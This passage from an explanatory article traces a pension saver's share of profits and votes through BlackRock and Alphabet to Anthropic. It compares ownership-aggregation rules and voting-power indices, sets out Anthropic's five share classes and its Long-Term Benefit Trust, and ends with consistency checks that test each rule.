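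Google's 13.4 per cent stake will probably shrink. Its shares were worth $147 billion at the offer price, less than 10 per cent of the $1.5 trillion valuation reported at the time. That valuation presumably includes shares that Anthropic has yet to issue. If Amazon converted all its notes into shares, for example, Google's stake would fall to about 12 per cent. Using the $1.5 trillion valuation, the teacher's share is 6.6 parts in 100 billion, so it is best given as a range from 6.6 to 9.

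This counts only her stake through Alphabet. Amazon owns 14.6 per cent of Anthropic. If BlackRock's clients own the same fraction of Amazon as of Alphabet, and her fund again supplies 1 per cent of their money, she has another $108 through Amazon. Any Anthropic shares that her index fund buys directly would add to her total.

### Where her control stops

The saver has no control over the pension fund, or over any company further along the chain. The calculation assumes that members have no say over the trustees, although some schemes let them elect a few. It also assumes the usual contract, under which the trustees can't tell BlackRock how to vote.

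A fund can avoid the break at the asset manager by voting its own shares. NBIM, which manages Norway's oil fund, published how it voted at Alphabet's 2026 meeting. It supported all ten directors. On the stock plan it set out its own view, that a large part of a chief executive's yearly pay should come as shares locked in for five to ten years. (Despite being called a pension fund, it has no individual members, so the owner at the top is the Norwegian state.)

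A fund can't outvote Alphabet's founders when they vote together. Larry Page has 27.4 per cent of the votes and Sergey Brin 25.3 per cent, almost entirely through Class B shares. Board nominees need a majority of the votes present, so with their combined 52.7 per cent the two can elect or reject anyone. Their share of the profits is much smaller. Simply Wall St's figures add up to 9.2 per cent, but the figure for Page exactly matches his Class B holding, so it probably leaves out any Class C shares he owns.

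The founders would lose their majority if they converted about 71 million Class B shares, just under a tenth of their holding, into Class A and sold them. Their combined votes would fall to half, and under the majority rule they would go from full control to none, though little would change in practice.

BlackRock's voting power depends on whether Page and Brin agree. If they always do, BlackRock has none. If they vote independently, and we treat all the other shareholders as an ocean of small ones, BlackRock's Shapley-Shubik index is 3.5 per cent, close to its share of the votes. Its Banzhaf measure is 50 per cent. Half of the ocean votes yes, so a majority needs another 27.9 per cent, which any two of Page, Brin and BlackRock can supply but none can supply alone. The Banzhaf method therefore gives a holder with 3 per cent of the votes the same power as one with 27 per cent, another example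 of how badly it can go wrong with an ocean.

### Anthropic's five share classes

At Anthropic the chain of control breaks completely, because Google's shares carry no vote at all. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of shares:

| Class | Holder | Money | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public, co-founders and others | Yes | One per share; 49.9% in total on general matters |
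| N | Mainly business partners, such as Google and Amazon | Yes | None, unless the law requires one |
| F (one share) | Company owned by the seven co-founders | No | 50.1% on general matters |
| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters only |

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each co-founder holds about 240 million Class A shares. The seven together hold roughly 1.68 billion, slightly fewer than Google. Yet their single Class F share carries more votes than all Class A shares combined, and issuing new stock can't dilute it. The co-founders have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, which would reduce their share of the profits but not their 50.1 per cent of the votes. Lichtenberg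 also reports that Anthropic warns investors in its filing that Class A votes will not normally change any result.

If neither side has a majority of the co-founders, the Class F share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes, a form of mirror voting. Seven people answering yes or no always produce a majority, so this should happen only if someone abstains or has left. If all seven vote by coin toss, each co-founder has a 31 per cent chance of casting the deciding vote. The share lapses once fewer than three of them have remained in the holding company for 90 days.

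The Long-Term Benefit Trust has the opposite mix of powers. It can't vote on general matters, but it appoints and removes most of the directors. In October, four of its five seats were filled by Neil Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, the security specialist Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Anthropic describes the trustees as financially disinterested. In the algebra of pyramid ownership, a controller with no share of the profits will accept any loss to the company in return for a private benefit, so the arrangement depends on the trustees having no private benefit to gain.

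Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the co-founders will largely run the company through Class F, that together with the employees they can overrule the trust, and that the trust takes over once enough of them leave. A map of owners should therefore have separate entries for board appointments, general votes and the power to overrule the trust. It also needs to record who votes shares on another owner's behalf. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, votes the shares of two charities.

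According to court documents described in DatacenterDynamics' *Google owns 14 percent of generative AI business Anthropic*, Google already had no votes, no board seats and no right to send an observer before its latest purchase, and its stake was limited to 15 per cent. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reports that any part of the latest $10 billion purchase that would take Google past an agreed threshold goes into a loan note instead. Google's Class N shares become Class A shares when it sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, so the buyer gets votes that Google never had.

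Contracts may give Google more influence than votes would. Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, according to Rijo. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033, however much it uses. In the first nine months of 2026, about 44 per cent of Anthropic's revenue came through the cloud marketplaces of Google, Amazon and Microsoft. This kind of influence isn't counted under any of the rules for combining stakes. On the map, it would be a link from Google to Anthropic with no percentage. It also gives the teacher no more influence, because Alphabet's managers decide how to use it and they answer to Page and Brin.

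### The result under each rule

If BlackRock let every saver direct her own part of its votes, the teacher would have 4.4 of the 14.18 billion votes at Alphabet. This hypothetical case helps separate the effect of the founders from that of the asset manager. The table gives her influence in parts per ten billion.

| Measure | Alphabet, if she directed her votes | Alphabet today | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
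| Share of profits | 6.7 | 6.7 | 0.9 |
| Votes multiplied | 3.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Weakest link | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Majority rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley-Shubik, founders independent | 3.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley-Shubik, founders always agree | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The weakest link in her chain is her one-millionth share of the pension fund, so that rule would give the same result even if the fund's small stake in Alphabet were ten times as large.

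The zeros for Anthropic appear only when votes are recorded separately from money. Someone who treated Google's 13.4 per cent as an ordinary voting stake and used the money column throughout would get 0.9 by multiplication and 10,000 by the weakest link, instead of the correct figure, zero.

### Allowing for what each layer loses

Her influence over Anthropic through votes is zero however faithfully everyone acts on her wishes, because retention can't repair a broken link. For Alphabet, the calculation is worth doing if she directs her votes. Three layers then have to act on her wishes. The trustees turn them into a policy, BlackRock applies it, and Alphabet's managers respond to the result. The managers count as a layer because shareholder proposals usually ask a board to act without compelling it to.

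Nobody has audited this chain, so all the values below are assumptions. Each value covers only the instructions that reached its layer intact, so the values can be multiplied. The last column shows the case where software casts BlackRock's votes and runs most of Alphabet's operations.

| Layer | People in every layer | Two layers automated |
|---|---|---|
| Trustees | 70–90% | 70–90% |
| BlackRock | 60–90% | 60–99% |
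| Alphabet's managers | 70–90% | 40–95% |
| **All three** | **29–73%** | **17–85%** |

Automation raises only the top of BlackRock's range, because software can apply a written voting policy almost perfectly. It widens the range for Alphabet's managers at both ends. A team of AI agents may follow clear orders more consistently than people do, but it can also forget the goal when it splits up the work. A researcher with better evidence on either point should change the values.

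Of the teacher's 3.1 parts per ten billion, between 0.9 and 2.3 remain with people in every layer, and between 0.5 and 2.6 remain with two layers automated. Automation makes the answer much less certain, but a single best estimate would not show this because the midpoints are about the same.

An audit would help most with Alphabet's automated operations. Moving that estimate from the bottom of its range to the top multiplies the result by 2.4, compared with 1.65 for BlackRock and 1.3 for the trustees.

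Today's figure of zero shouldn't be merged into this range. It comes from a contract that the trustees could try to renegotiate next year, whereas the spread from 0.5 to 2.6 comes from not knowing how the layers behave. "Between 0 and 2.6" would hide which of the two somebody could fix. A report on this chain could instead have four lines:

| Quantity | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's profits through Alphabet | 6.6 to 9 parts in 100 billion |
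| Influence over Anthropic through votes | 0 |
| Influence over Alphabet today | 0 |
| Influence over Alphabet if she directed her votes and the founders disagreed | About 0.5 to 2.6 parts in ten billion |

### All savers together

One saver's $98 is negligible, but on these assumptions there are 100 million such savers behind BlackRock's stake.

| Group | Share of Alphabet's profits | Part of Google's Anthropic stake | Votes at Alphabet |
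|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the teacher's pension fund | 0.07% | $98 million | 0.03% |
| All BlackRock's clients | 6.7% | $9.8 billion | 3.1% |
| BlackRock's and Vanguard's clients | 14.6% | $21 billion | 6.8% |
| Everyone except Page and Brin | Up to 91% | Up to $134 billion | 47.3% |

Savers' money adds up automatically, but their votes add up only if they can direct them and want the same thing. If BlackRock's savers took part at the rate of Vanguard's Investor Choice programme, about 2.3 per cent, they would direct 0.07 per cent of Alphabet's votes, and they might disagree with each other.

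Pension trustees could do this more easily than individuals. A hundred funds the size of the teacher's would cover BlackRock's entire holding, and a hundred boards of trustees can agree on a policy, which 100 million people can't. The boards would have to take back the votes, through separate accounts or a voting choice programme, and then all give their managers the same instructions. Each board would also have to find out what its members want, or the votes would reflect only the trustees' opinions.

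Even then, if all of Alphabet's other shareholders voted together, they would lose to Page and Brin by 47.3 per cent to 52.7, so the savers need one of the founders on their side. With Page, they would need about 48 per cent of the votes that neither founder holds, and with Brin about 52 per cent. A block of 3 per cent could well decide a vote on which the founders split, but nobody outside the company knows how often they disagree.

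Some investors have tried to change the voting rules. *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, from PRI, a network of responsible investors, contains a proposal for one vote per share, phased in within about seven years. If Class A and Class B shares had equal votes now, Page and Brin would have 11.2 per cent of the votes, and BlackRock and Vanguard together would have 14.6 per cent. But the proposal has to pass under the existing voting rules, so it needs support from at least one of the people whose voting power it would reduce.

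Even if the savers won at Alphabet, they would gain no votes at Anthropic. They would gain a say over Google's contracts with Anthropic, and over whether Google keeps its Anthropic shares or sells them to someone who can vote.

### Four checks on a result

Anyone can run a few simple checks on a calculation like this, without new data.

The final owners' shares of Anthropic's profits add up to 100 per cent. Through Google, BlackRock's clients have 0.9 per cent of Anthropic, Vanguard's have 1.1 per cent, Page and Brin have 1.2 per cent and Alphabet's other shareholders have 10.2 per cent, which adds up to Google's 13.4 per cent. Amazon's shareholders have 14.6 per cent and everyone else has 72 per cent. That 72 per cent includes 847 million Class N shares belonging to Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, which are listed separately because no person owns them.

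The weakest-link rule greatly overstates savers' influence. It gives each of the pension fund's million members a millionth of the influence over Alphabet, so together they have 100 per cent, even though the fund has only 0.03 per cent of the votes. By the same rule, all BlackRock's savers together would have 10,000 per cent. The majority rule gives a total of zero, because no single holder has more than half of Alphabet's votes. Unscaled Banzhaf measures give Page, Brin and BlackRock 50 per cent each, so those three alone have 150 per cent.

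Adding a shell company that decides nothing should not change anyone's influence. If Google held its stake in Anthropic through a wholly owned shell of this kind, all the rules for combining stakes would give the same results as before, because multiplying by 100 per cent has no effect and neither does taking the smaller of 100 and 13.4. A calculation that retains 90 per cent of influence at every layer fails this test, because the shell would remove a tenth of everyone's influence. Network Power Flow also fails, because it takes off 15 per cent at each link. A calculation that uses retention should set it to 100 per cent for a shell that decides nothing.

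**Does merging two layers with the same decision-maker change anything?** Suppose a woman has 51 per cent of a holding company that has 90 per cent of an operating company. She decides how the holding company votes, so for control we can treat the two as one holder with 90 per cent. Multiplying votes gives 46 per cent before the merger and 90 per cent after it, and the weakest link gives 51 and then 90. Both fail. The majority rule and both voting power indices give 100 per cent each time. (If she ran the holding company with only 30 per cent because nobody opposed her, the majority rule would fail too, and so would the Shapley-Shubik index.)

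Holders at the same level of a chain can cause the same problem. Vanguard used to report a single stake in Alphabet, but since an internal reorganisation in January its units have reported separately, and Alphabet no longer lists it among the holders above 5 per cent. Vanguard's two voting teams still have identical policies for American companies. If we take Vanguard out of the ocean, BlackRock's Banzhaf measure is 25 per cent when we count Vanguard as one voter with 3.7 per cent, and 37.5 per cent when we count it as two equal voters, although nobody's votes have changed. BlackRock's Shapley-Shubik index is about 3.5 per cent in both cases.

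| Method | Adds up to 100% | Ignores an empty shell | Survives merging two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profits multiplied | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Votes multiplied | Yes | Yes | No |
| Weakest link | No | Yes | No |
| Majority rule | Not if nobody has a majority | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley-Shubik indices multiplied | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Banzhaf measures multiplied | No | Yes | Yes |
| Same retention for every layer | – | No | No |

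**The ranking of owners can change with the rule.** The teacher, if she could direct her 4.4 votes, can be compared with a neighbour who owns 100 Class A shares and votes them himself. Multiplying votes puts the neighbour far ahead, by 71 parts per ten billion to 3.1, and the Shapley-Shubik index gives the same ranking. The weakest-link rule puts the teacher ahead by 10,000 to 71, which is absurd.

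Two rules can produce different rankings without either being wrong, because they may measure different things. At Alphabet, Vanguard's and BlackRock's clients rank ahead of either founder by profits in the available data, but Page and Brin rank first by votes. At Anthropic, the co-founders rank first on general votes and the trust has none, but the trust ranks first on board appointments. A researcher who finds such a difference should publish both rankings and name the decision each one applies to.
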